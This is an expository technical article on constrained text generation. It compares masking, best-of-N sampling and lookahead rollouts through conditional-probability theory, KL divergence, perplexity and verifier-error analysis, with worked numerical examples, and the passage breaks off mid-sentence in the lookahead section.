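# Enforcing Output Constraints While a Language Model Generates: Lookahead Sampling Compared with Best-of-N

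## What it means to enforce a constraint during generation

Constrained generation means making a language model's output meet a stated requirement. The requirement may be formal, such as that the output parse in the JSON data format, or it may concern meaning, such as that a reply contain no insults. Developers can retrain the model to meet the requirement, or they can leave the model unchanged and intervene only while it generates text, either by discarding finished texts that fail or by steering the choice of each word. The generation-time methods all use the same small piece of probability theory.

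### Tokens, prefixes and sampling

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model assigns a probability to every candidate. In the book's illustration, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08 after "So long and thanks for". To generate text, a program draws one candidate at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

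Real models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. The German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words and comes to 27 tokens. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens. The prompt is the text that a user supplies at the start. The prefix is the prompt plus any tokens generated so far, and the continuation is everything after the prefix, up to the end of the output. The base model is the unmodified model that generates the text.

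Aboulalaâ offers a picture of the draw: cut a line of length one into pieces, one per token, each as long as its token is probable, and throw a dart at the line. The probability of a whole text $x = x_1 \dots x_T$ is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given what came before:

$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the prefix before token $t$, including the prompt. Sampling one token at a time from the model's next-token distribution gives an exact draw from its distribution over whole texts, even though each step samples only the next token, without accounting for what comes later. Many systems adjust the next-token distribution before sampling. Temperature evens out the probabilities or exaggerates their differences, while top-k and top-p sampling remove the least probable tokens. The argument below holds for whatever next-token distribution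 a system finally samples from.

### Rules and classifiers

*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) formally defines a constraint as the set of texts that satisfy it. In practice, a program also needs a way to check whether a given text belongs to that set.

For some constraints, such as containing a keyword or parsing as JSON or as a database query, a formal rule determines whether the text complies. A program can often apply such rules to unfinished text. For example, after an opening brace, a field name and a colon, a JSON parser can already exclude a closing brace as the next character, because no valid document continues that way. Masking means checking every token in the vocabulary like this, setting the probabilities of the forbidden ones to zero and rescaling the rest.

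Toxicity, sentiment and topic are harder to specify with rules. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "he's got some attitude!", which is snarky even though no particular token is. No grammar describes the set of snarky sentences, so developers use a classifier, usually a neural network, that takes a complete text and returns a number between 0 and 1. A verifier is any program, whether rule or classifier, that scores finished texts for a constraint, and its output is the constraint score. When a yes-or-no answer is needed, developers set a threshold, and the share of outputs above it is the satisfaction rate. Ahmed and colleagues set the threshold for positive sentiment at 0.8 in one of their experiments on film reviews.

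A classifier is much less useful than a parser for checking unfinished text. It can score half a sentence, but the second half may reverse the result. Ahmed and colleagues also say they know of no efficient way to update a neural verifier's score when a token is added, because the network has to read the whole text again. Classifiers also make mistakes, so a high satisfaction rate, as measured by a classifier, doesn't establish that a human reader would find the outputs acceptable.

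Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, object to retraining the model because it takes substantial data and computation, developers must repeat it for each new attribute or combination of attributes, and it can damage the model's fluency and diversity. Asking for the property in the prompt takes almost no effort and is good enough for many purposes, but it doesn't guarantee that the output will have the property. When Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, prompted the language model Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct for a binary string ending in 1, the output met that requirement around 90% of the time.

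A failure rate of one in ten is a serious fault when another program reads the output, even if it would only be a nuisance in conversation. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, point out that even minor syntax errors cause immediate failures downstream. According to *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026), prompting and fine-tuning only shift the probabilities of tokens, whereas masking removes forbidden continuations. Masking still doesn't guarantee usable output, because a valid JSON document can contain the wrong data, and a text can hit its length limit before the last bracket closes.

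### The conditional distribution

Satisfying a constraint is easy if nothing else matters. A program that answers every prompt with the same harmless sentence will pass any toxicity check. So a method needs a second aim, and the usual one is to disturb the base model as little as possible: keep the texts that pass, throw out the rest, and rescale what remains so that the probabilities sum to one. Write $C$ for the set of texts that meet the constraint. The conditional distribution is

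$$p(x \mid C) = \frac{p(x)\,\mathbf{1}[x \in C]}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\,\mathbf{1}[x' \in C]}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[x \in C]$ equals 1 if the text passes and 0 if it fails. The denominator is the base rate, the probability that one ordinary sample from the base model meets the constraint. Because every passing text is divided by the same number, the proportions among them survive. If the base model produces one acceptable answer five times as often as another, so does the conditional distribution. For a classifier that returns a graded score, Ahmed and colleagues put the score in place of the 0 or 1, so that a text with a score of 0.9 keeps nine-tenths of its weight before the rescaling.

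Rejection sampling is a simple way to sample from this distribution. It draws complete texts from the base model and checks each one until one satisfies the constraint. The first text to pass is an exact draw from $p(x \mid C)$. The average number of attempts is one divided by the base rate, which is the fraction of the base model's samples that satisfy the constraint. This is two attempts if half of all samples pass, and a million if one in a million does. Park and colleagues call the procedure intractably slow when the base model puts most of its probability outside the constraint.

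It would be far better to build the text token by token, as in ordinary generation, with probabilities adjusted so that nothing has to be thrown away. Bayes' theorem says what the adjusted probabilities are. In general, $P(A \mid B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)/P(B)$. Let $A$ be the event that the next token is $x_t$, let $B$ be the event that the finished text meets the constraint, and take everything as given the prefix $x_{<t}$:

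$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, C) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \; p(C \mid x_{<t}, x_t)}{p(C \mid x_{<t})}$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so it only rescales, and the rule becomes

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, C) \;\propto\; p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \times p(C \mid x_{<t}, x_t)$$

The first factor is the ordinary next-token probability, which takes one run of the model to compute. The second is the future satisfaction probability, which is the chance that the finished text will meet the constraint if this token comes next and the base model generates the rest without intervention. A token gains weight if most of its continuations meet the constraint and loses weight if almost none do.

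Following this rule at every step samples exactly from the conditional distribution. When we multiply the rule's probabilities over all the steps of a text, the denominator at each step after the first cancels the future satisfaction probability from the step before. The product is $p(x)$ divided by the base rate if the text passes, and zero if it fails.

Researchers working on different problems have arrived at this second factor and given it different names. Park and colleagues, who work on grammars, call it expected future grammaticality, and Weng and colleagues, who work on attributes such as toxicity, call it the expected attribute probability. In *Attention Meets Reachability*, Alpay and Senturk (2026) identify the whole rule as a Doob h-transform, a standard construction in probability theory for conditioning a random process on its eventual outcome.

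### Why the second factor is intractable

Written out, the future satisfaction probability is a sum over every way the text could go on:

$$p(C \mid x_{\le t}) = \sum_{x_{>t}} p(x_{>t} \mid x_{\le t})\,\mathbf{1}[x \in C]$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 25 tokens remaining, the sum has $50{,}000^{25}$ terms, or about $3 \times 10^{117}$. Each term requires the model's probability for that continuation and the verifier's output for the resulting text. The rule requires a separate sum for every candidate token at every step.

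*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) proves that a general shortcut for computing this sum is unlikely to exist, even for a constraint as simple as "the text is exactly $L$ tokens long". The proof builds a model from any logical formula in $m$ true-or-false variables. The model first emits $m$ random bits, which assign true or false to each variable. If the assignment makes the formula true, the text ends immediately, at length $m+1$. Otherwise, the model emits one more token before the end.

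The probability that a text has length exactly $m+1$ is therefore the number of satisfying assignments divided by $2^m$. A method for computing that probability could be used to count the satisfying assignments of any logical formula. This makes the problem #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem of counting solutions that are individually easy to check. No efficient method is known for #P-hard problems.

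Unless a widely believed assumption in complexity theory is false, this theorem rules out an efficient exact algorithm that works for every model. It is a worst-case result, and its proof uses a model constructed to be difficult. Practical methods use only estimates, and the theorem does not show that it is hard to estimate the chance of a toxic ending to an ordinary English sentence.

Pachet and Roy also point out that conditioning on the past is trivial, since texts that start with a given phrase can be generated by continuing from that phrase, but conditioning on the future is hard. Models that keep only a bounded memory of the text so far, such as Markov chains, are an exception, because dynamic programming can compute the sum exactly for them under many formal rules. Large language models have no such compact summary, since each token can depend on the entire prefix. Ahmed and colleagues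 see a second obstacle when the verifier is a neural network, because then the set of passing texts has no usable structure either. A grammar removes only the second obstacle, so even JSON has no exact rule that can be computed efficiently.

### A two-token example

As a small example, suppose a model generates texts of exactly two tokens. The first token is *a* with probability 0.9 or *b* with probability 0.1. The second is "good" with probability 0.01 after *a* and 0.5 after *b*; otherwise it is another word. The constraint is that the text must end in "good".

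| Text | Base model | Exact conditioning | Forbidding the wrong last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* good | 0.009 | 0.153 | 0.9 |
| *b* good | 0.050 | 0.847 | 0.1 |
| *a* and another word | 0.891 | 0 | 0 |
| *b* and another word | 0.050 | 0 | 0 |

For the first token, the exact rule multiplies 0.9 by 0.01 for *a*, giving 0.009, and 0.1 by 0.5 for *b*, giving 0.05. These products sum to the base rate of 0.059, so rejection sampling would need about 17 attempts per accepted text, while the exact rule needs one. Dividing each product by 0.059 gives *b* a probability of about 85% as the first token, compared with 10% under the base model.

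Masking, by contrast, forbids nothing at the first step, because both *a* and *b* can still lead to "good", so the base probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 stand. At the second step it removes every word except "good". The text therefore always satisfies the constraint, but it starts with *b* only 10% of the time. The base model makes "*b* good" more than five times as likely as "*a* good", whereas masking makes "*a* good" nine times as likely as "*b* good".

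Masking and exact conditioning agree only when every permitted token has the same probability of leading to an output that satisfies the constraint, in which case that probability cancels out. Alpay and Senturk prove bounds on the distortion at a single step, based on how widely this probability varies among the permitted tokens. In their small example, masking starts with the token *b* 40% of the time, while exact conditioning would do so about 6% of the time.

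Özgü and colleagues consider five-digit binary strings, all equally likely under the model, and a grammar that accepts every string starting with 1 but only 00000 among those starting with 0. Exact conditioning gives each of the 17 valid strings a probability of 1/17. Masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, because half of all strings start with 0 and the grammar then allows only one continuation. Real systems that mask tokens distort probabilities in the same way, to varying degrees.

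This distortion may not matter to someone who only needs a file that parses. Park and colleagues argue that it ultimately lowers quality, since it produces texts that are grammatical but improbable under the model. The example supports them on a small scale, since masking returns "*a* good" nine times in ten, while the base model would write it less than once in a hundred tries. Their argument assumes that the model's proportions are worth preserving, but Aboulalaâ cautions that high probability under a language model means a text is typical, not that it is correct. The proportions are probably the best available guide to fluent, natural text, but they are less reliable for deciding which of two valid answers is true.

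### KL divergence and perplexity

Two formulas put numbers on these differences. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far a distribution $q$ has moved from another distribution $p$:

$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x) \log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

The KL divergence of $q$ from $p$ is the average of $\log(q(x)/p(x))$ over texts $x$ drawn from $q$. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In the two-token example, using natural logarithms, the divergence from the base model is 2.83 for exact conditioning and 4.21 for masking.

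The first figure is the logarithm of one over the base rate, and no method that always satisfies the constraint can achieve a lower value. For any such method $q$, $D(q \,\|\, p) = D(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid C)) + \log(1/\text{base rate})$, and the first term is zero only when $q$ is the conditional distribution. Conditioning therefore changes the model as little as possible, as measured by $D$, while always satisfying the constraint. The lower the base rate, the further even a perfect method must depart from the original model.

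Computing a KL divergence requires the probability that a method gives to each text, and for many samplers nobody can write that down. Perplexity needs only the texts and a model to score them:

$$\text{perplexity}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for each token under the scoring model. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* illustrates this with a language of three colour words. If each has probability 1/3, every text has a perplexity of exactly 3. If "red" has probability 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, the text "red red red red blue" has a perplexity of 1.89, because most of it was easy to predict.

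The model used to measure a text's perplexity can be different from the model that wrote it. Ahmed and colleagues generated text with a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and scored it with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. A perplexity figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which model measured it, and methods can be compared on perplexity only when the same model scored all their outputs.

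Best-of-N and lookahead are two ways to approximate the conditional distribution when the exact rule can't be computed in practice. Best-of-N ignores the second factor during generation. It samples N complete texts independently from the base model and returns the one with the highest constraint score. Lookahead estimates the second factor before each token or block of tokens and uses the estimate to steer generation. SConE, which Ahmed and colleagues tested directly against best-of-N, is a lookahead method. The main points of comparison are how often the outputs satisfy the constraint, how much computation each output requires, and how perplexity changes.

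## Best-of-N sampling and its limits

Best-of-N sampling draws N complete texts for the same prompt and returns the one that the verifier scores highest. It needs no training and no access to the model's token probabilities, and a program can generate the N texts in parallel.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave an early description of best-of-N sampling in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. To improve summaries of Reddit posts, they used a reward model as the verifier. This is a network that learns from human comparisons to predict which of two summaries a person would prefer. Their main method was reinforcement learning, which changes the summarising model to raise the predicted preference. As a simple alternative, they sampled N summaries at temperature 0.7, with N between 8 and 512, and kept the top-scoring one. Later variants select block by block or drop weak candidates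 early to save computation.

### How many samples a constraint needs

Write $p$, standing alone, for the base rate, while $p(x)$ remains the base model's probability of a text $x$. One sample fails the constraint with probability $1-p$. The samples are independent, so all N fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. In every other case the batch contains a passing text, and best-of-N returns one:

$$P(\text{success}) = 1-(1-p)^N$$

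Setting this equal to a target $s$ and solving gives $N = \log(1-s)/\log(1-p)$, rounded up.

| Base rate | Success with N = 10 | Success with N = 100 | Samples for 95% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 0.01 | 9.6% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 2,995 |

For small base rates, the last column is close to $3/p$ because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Rejection sampling averages only $1/p$ attempts because it stops at the first success, whereas best-of-N always draws N samples. But best-of-N uses a fixed amount of compute and can generate all its samples at once.

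### Why an average base rate misleads

The formula holds for a single prompt. Prompts differ in their base rates, so putting the average rate into the formula overestimates the overall success rate. Suppose half the prompts have a base rate of 0.2 and half have 0.001. Best-of-10 succeeds on 89% of the first half and 1% of the second, or 45% overall. Putting the average rate of 0.1005 into the formula gives 65%.

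The discrepancy grows with more samples. With N = 100, the mixed set reaches 55% success, while the mean rate predicts almost complete success. Satisfying the constraint on 95% of the mixed set takes 2,302 samples per prompt instead of 29. The success curve flattens as the base rate rises, so the easy prompts soon reach near-certain success and can't make up for the hard ones.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found the same effect in real data. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem from the mathematics benchmark MATH 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer on 96% of problems. Using each problem's measured solve rate instead gives 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

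The shape of the curve changes as well. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, point out that failure on any single problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but that the average over a set of problems can fall only as a power law, which is much slower. This happens when enough problems have success rates close to zero. For instance, if base rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate would be

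$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^N \, dp = \frac{1}{N+1}$$

which is still 9% at ten samples. A prompt with the mean rate of 0.5 would fail only 0.1% of the time. So a satisfaction rate measured with one sample per prompt is a poor guide to how best-of-N will do. Forecasting it takes several samples on each prompt, enough to see how the base rates spread out, and Iyengar typically uses between 8 and 64.

### What a pass/fail verifier returns

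Best-of-N has a useful property when the verifier only passes or fails a text and makes no mistakes: every successful output is an exact draw from the conditional distribution. To see why, suppose several texts pass and the program returns the first of them. It returns a particular passing text $x$ from position $k$ if the first $k-1$ samples fail and sample $k$ is $x$. Adding up the positions gives

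$$P(\text{output is } x) = \sum_{k=1}^{N} (1-p)^{k-1}\, p(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p}\left(1-(1-p)^N\right)$$

The bracketed term is the probability of success. Dividing by it leaves the conditional distribution $p(x)/p$, which does not depend on N. A small N therefore makes success less likely but does not change the distribution of successful outputs.

Choosing at random among the passing texts works equally well. A tie-break that depends on the texts themselves, such as preferring the shortest, would bias the result.

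In the earlier two-token example, the base rate was 0.059, so best-of-10 succeeds only 46% of the time. But 85% of those successes are "*b* good", the same share as under the exact rule, compared with 10% under masking. Best-of-N also returns the winning text's score, so a program can detect a failure and withhold the text or try again.

The same calculation gives the KL divergence from the base model. With $S$ for the probability of success, best-of-N multiplies the probability of each passing text by $S/p$ and that of each failing text by $(1-S)/(1-p)$, so

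$$D = S\log\frac{S}{p} + (1-S)\log\frac{1-S}{1-p}$$

As N grows, this rises towards $\log(1/p)$, the minimum for any method that always satisfies the constraint, and it never goes above that.

### What changes when the verifier gives a grade

With a graded score, best-of-N returns the highest-scoring sample. This affects which of the texts that clear a given threshold is returned, but not how often the output clears it, because the highest score clears the threshold exactly when at least one score does.

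Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the distribution of the selected text, assuming that no two texts have the same score. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that an ordinary sample scores no higher than $x$, and $F^-(x)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner is $x$ when all N samples score no higher than $x$ but not all of them score lower:

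$$\pi_N(x) = F(x)^N - F^-(x)^N$$

When each text is improbable, as long texts are, best-of-N sampling multiplies a text's base probability by about $N u^{N-1}$, where $u$ is the text's score percentile among the base model's outputs, written as a fraction. With N = 10, the best text becomes ten times as likely, a text at the 90th percentile about four times as likely, and the median text about one-fiftieth as likely.

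Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores. It chooses a text that scores 0.98 over one that scores 0.97, just as it would over one that scores 0.1. Weighting the texts in proportion to their scores, as in the graded target that Ahmed and colleagues use, would give the first two almost equal weight.

Suppose the threshold admits the top 10% of the base model's texts. Under exact conditioning, 10% of the outputs would come from the top 1%. Among passing outputs, that share rises to 15% with best-of-10 and 63% with best-of-100. This extra concentration at the top doesn't raise the satisfaction rate, which would be the same if the program picked at random among the passing texts.

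#### The KL divergence of the selected text

Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula $\log N - (N-1)/N$ is only an upper bound on the KL divergence between best-of-N sampling and the original model. Researchers had used the formula for years to measure how far best-of-N moves a model, and Stiennon and colleagues reported it as the exact divergence, 1.2 for N = 8 and 5.2 for N = 512.

Their proof can use the dart picture again. Lay every complete text along a line of length one in order of constraint score, and give each a piece as long as its probability. One dart thrown at random is an ordinary sample. Best-of-N throws N darts and keeps the one furthest to the right, which lands below a point $v$ with probability $v^N$ and therefore has density $Nv^{N-1}$. The KL divergence of that dart's position from the position of a single dart is

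$$\int_0^1 N v^{N-1} \log\left(N v^{N-1}\right) dv = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

But the output depends only on which piece the dart hit, not where in the piece it landed. Merging all the positions within a piece can never increase the KL divergence, and here it reduces the divergence because the density varies within each piece. So the true divergence is lower than the formula gives whenever N is more than one and the number of possible texts is finite.

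The gap can be large even for a coin flip. Suppose the model produces "heads" or "tails" with equal probability, and the verifier scores heads higher. Best-of-N returns tails only if all N samples are tails, which has probability $2^{-N}$. Always returning heads would give a divergence of only $\log 2$, about 0.69, so best-of-N can't exceed that at any N. The formula gives 1.40 at N = 10 and 5.91 at N = 1,000.

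Beirami and colleagues bound the gap by $2N(N-1)$ times the probability that two ordinary samples are identical. The formula is therefore accurate for long, open-ended texts and moderate N, but poor for prompts with few plausible answers. With Gemma 9B, it was already loose at around N = 20 for questions such as "What is the capital of France?" Published comparisons that relied on it have overstated how far best-of-N was from its base model.

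#### The win rate

The win rate is the probability that the selected text scores higher than a fresh sample from the base model, with ties counting half. Best-of-N draws N samples, and the opponent is one more. If ties are impossible, each of the N + 1 samples is equally likely to score highest, so best-of-N wins with probability $N/(N+1)$. Beirami and colleagues prove that ties can only lower this figure. In the coin example, the win rate levels off at 75% because half of the opponents are also heads, which makes a tie.

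They also compare best-of-N with rejection sampling against a score threshold. If a sample from the base model clears the threshold with probability $w$, rejection sampling has a win rate of $1 - w/2$ and a KL divergence of $\log(1/w)$, and it needs $1/w$ attempts on average. Best-of-10 has a 91% win rate when ties are negligible, and rejection sampling matches it when $w$ is 0.18. That takes 5.5 attempts on average instead of ten, but the divergence is 1.70 instead of 1.40. In general, rejection sampling reaches a given win rate with less computation than best-of-N but departs further from the base model.

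All these wins are measured with the same verifier that selected the outputs. A 99% win rate at N = 100 follows from ranking alone and would hold even if the verifier's scores had no relation to the constraint.

### Selecting for the verifier's mistakes

Even a pass/fail verifier that makes mistakes puts a limit on what more samples can achieve. Let it accept a share $\tau$ of the texts that truly meet the constraint and a share $f$ of those that don't. If the program returns a random accepted text, Iyengar shows that the probability of a truly good output is

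$$\frac{\tau p}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right), \qquad s = \tau p + f(1-p)$$

Here $s$ is the probability that the verifier accepts one sample. The bracket tends to 1 as N grows, so the fraction in front is a ceiling. For a verifier that accepts 95% of good texts and 2% of bad ones, the ceiling is 84% at a base rate of 0.1, 32% at 0.01, and under 5% at 0.001. When good texts are rare, most accepted texts are therefore bad, even though the satisfaction rate measured by the same verifier climbs towards 100% as N grows.

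A second verifier helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers on the MATH-500 benchmark were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote among repeated judgements lowers the ceiling whenever it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Iyengar found that this happened on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

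As N grows, true success on a given prompt levels off but never falls with accept-or-reject selection, whereas it can fall when the candidate with the highest graded score is selected. A high score can come from a good text or from a large scoring error in the text's favour, and having more candidates makes it more likely that one with a large error is selected. This effect is usually called reward hacking or over-optimisation. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's worth.

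Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out when the decline happens. They treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct text and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose the scores of each group follow a bell curve, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$ for correct and wrong texts. The highest of $n$ such scores grows roughly as $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$. At small N the means decide the contest, and at large N the spreads do. If correct texts score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls, eventually to zero. The two maxima draw level near

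$$n^\star = e^{r^2/2}, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}$$

This gives only the scale of the best N, and it is extremely sensitive to $\sigma_w$. With means one point apart and $\sigma_c = 1$, the crossover comes at about 7 samples if $\sigma_w = 1.5$ and at about 3,000 if $\sigma_w = 1.25$. The verifier's average accuracy isn't enough to choose a safe N, because it gives little information about the verifier's highest scores.

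Stiennon and colleagues had already seen such declines in 2020. When they used best-of-N to maximise ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, human approval peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they maximised their reward models. But the reward models were biased towards longer summaries. When a human edit improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher only 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time. Selecting strongly on that score would presumably favour long summaries.

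Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, raised N to 8,192 on GSM8K, a set of elementary-school math problems, using the small model Phi-3-Mini. Accuracy ended 5.6% below the base model's when a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters selected the answers, and 13% above it when the reward model had 7 billion.

Their theory explains why rare constraints are especially exposed. They measure the shortfall in true quality against a better reference distribution, and the key quantity is coverage, meaning how much more probable the reference makes good texts than the base model does. For a constraint that a text either meets or fails, the natural reference is the conditional distribution, which multiplies the probability of every good text by $1/p$. One of their bounds then becomes, for N of at least $1/p$ and up to constant factors,

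$$\text{shortfall} \lesssim e^{-pN} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\varepsilon^2$ is the verifier's mean squared error on ordinary samples. The first term is the risk of finding no good text, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is the cost of the verifier's errors. Best-of-N can make any text up to N times as likely, so the mean squared error on its outputs can be up to N times what it is on ordinary samples.

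Choosing N a little above $1/p$ balances the two terms and leaves a shortfall of about $\varepsilon/\sqrt{p}$, ignoring a logarithm. If the base rate drops from 0.1 to 0.001, the verifier's mean squared error must be a hundred times smaller to keep the same guarantee. The bound describes the worst case, and a verifier whose errors are harmless among its highest scores will do better. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the loss does grow as $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$, so no sharper analysis could remove that term in general.

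### Remedies

The obvious remedy is to stop at a moderate N. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, true quality either moves in one direction as N grows or changes direction exactly once, which makes the best N easy to search for. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the turning point from a set of texts that have both a verifier score and a trustworthy score, perhaps from people or a much more expensive model. Yano and colleagues don't need trustworthy scores. They fit two bell curves to the verifier's scores, assume that the one with the higher mean belongs to the correct texts, and stop sampling near the estimated crossover. That assumption fails when the verifier scores wrong texts higher on average.

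Another approach keeps N large but selects less greedily. Soft best-of-N, which Khalaf and colleagues test, picks one of the N candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\lambda \times \text{score}}$. A small $\lambda$ stays close to the base model, while a large one approaches always taking the highest-scoring candidate. In one experiment, they generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and reversed the relation between score and quality in the top 5%. From about N = 50, soft selection with the best $\lambda$ gave 10% higher true quality than taking the highest-scoring candidate.

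Huang and colleagues propose InferenceTimePessimism, which gives no weight to texts that score below a computed cut-off and weights the rest only in proportion to how far they score above it. They prove that its guarantee doesn't worsen as N grows. On GSM8K with the weakest reward model, it gained 0.9% where best-of-N lost 5.6%. With the strongest reward model, it gained 12.4% where best-of-N gained 13.1%, a difference within the margin of error. The method seems more useful for limiting the harm from a bad reward model than for improving results in general.

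Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, dispute part of this case against best-of-N. Huang and colleagues, including Block, had shown that it can fall short of the best achievable expected quality even with an ideal N. Sriraman and Block answer that the true win rate is a more natural target, because developers usually train and judge reward models by pairwise comparison. They show that a well-tuned best-of-N is optimal by that measure, up to a logarithmic factor. They agree that a large N still leads to reward hacking. Their remedy is to draw N samples and return one at random from the top $N/M$, for a fixed $M$.

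As N grows, this procedure approaches the base model conditioned on a score in the top $1/M$, that is, conditioned on a score threshold. To enforce a constraint, it is enough to choose at random among the samples that meet the threshold the application requires. This gives the same measured satisfaction rate as choosing the highest-scoring sample. No text becomes more than $1/w$ times as likely as under the base model, where $w$ is the share of base-model samples that meet the threshold, so selection pressure stays bounded as N grows.

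Choosing the highest-scoring text can still give better outputs if the verifier is more reliable at the top of its range than just above the threshold. Iyengar treats this as an empirical question, which a developer can settle by checking a sample of high-scoring texts by hand. Choosing at random among the accepted texts does not change the ceiling set by false acceptances, which depends only on the base rate and the verifier's two error rates.

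## Lookahead by sampling continuations or training a predictor

Best-of-N finishes every text it starts, even when the opening words have already made success unlikely. Lookahead avoids this waste if a program can estimate, from an incomplete text, the probability that the finished text will satisfy the constraints. The program can sample several continuations and check whether they satisfy the constraints, or use a model trained to predict the outcome from the prefix. Sequential Monte Carlo, a family of statistical methods, can use either kind of estimate to manage many partial texts at once.

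### Rollouts

A rollout is a continuation that a program generates only to evaluate a prefix. To choose one token, the program takes the $k$ most probable candidates from the base model, appends each to the prefix and generates $m$ continuations of $d$ tokens from each result. The verifier scores these texts, and a candidate's average score is its estimated future satisfaction probability. The program multiplies each candidate's base probability by this estimate, rescales the products to sum to 1 and samples a token. A greedier version picks the candidate with the highest product. Both versions then discard the rollouts and repeat the process for the next token.

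If the rollouts are ordinary samples from the base model and run to the end of the text, the estimate is correct on average for any $m$. In practice $k$, $m$ and $d$ all have to be small, and each limit causes its own error.

Candidates outside the top $k$ get a probability of zero. In the two-token example, where the text must end in "good", $k = 1$ would leave only *a* as the first token, although 85% of the satisfying texts begin with *b*. This cutoff is a risk for rare constraints, because the tokens they need may rank low under the base model.

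A small $m$ makes the estimate noisy. With a pass/fail verifier and a true probability $q$, the estimate has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{q(1-q)/m}$, and it is exactly zero with probability $(1-q)^m$. For $q = 0.01$:

| Rollouts per candidate | Chance that the estimate is zero | Smallest estimate above zero | Standard deviation, as a multiple of $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.1 | 3.1 |
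| 100 | 37% | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.002 | 0.4 |

With ten rollouts, the program therefore rules the token out nine times in ten, and otherwise overrates it at least tenfold. If every candidate's estimate is zero, the program has to fall back on the base probabilities. Reducing the standard deviation to a tenth of $q$ would take 9,900 rollouts per candidate.

These errors don't average out over many generated texts, even though each estimate is unbiased, because the rule divides by the sum of the estimates. Suppose the program in the two-token example runs five rollouts after *a*, where the true probability is 0.01, and five after *b*, where it is 0.5. Exact conditioning starts with *a* 15% of the time. Rollouts reduce this to about 4%, excluding the 3% of cases in which all ten fail. The output nearly always satisfies the constraint, but one of the two acceptable texts appears much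 less often than it should.

Graded scores are usually less noisy than pass/fail results, since average scores of 0.02 and 0.05 still rank two candidates when neither would pass. Rollouts also work better when success is common. Twenty rollouts can usually distinguish a candidate that leads to harmless text 95% of the time from one that does so 70% of the time. Rollouts are weakest on constraints that are rarely satisfied, where best-of-N also works poorly.

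A short horizon $d$ introduces a bias that extra rollouts can't remove. Suppose 100 tokens remain, and each has a 0.2% chance of breaking the constraint after candidate A and a 1% chance after candidate B. The finished text then passes 82% of the time after A and 37% of the time after B, so exact conditioning favours A by a factor of 2.2. Over a horizon of ten tokens, the pass rates are 98% and 90%, and the factor is only 1.08. If the constraint requires a word that usually comes 30 tokens later, ten-token rollouts will almost always score zero. The verifier also has to judge unfinished text, which causes further errors that a later section covers.

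### Estimates from the model's own probabilities

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2021), in *NEUROLOGIC A\*esque Decoding*, found a way around the zeros for constraints that require particular words or phrases. The name refers to A\*, a search algorithm that ranks partial paths by the cost so far plus an estimate of the cost still to come. Their method is a form of beam search, which keeps several of the highest-scoring partial texts at each step instead of sampling one. In the notation used here, the score of a partial text is

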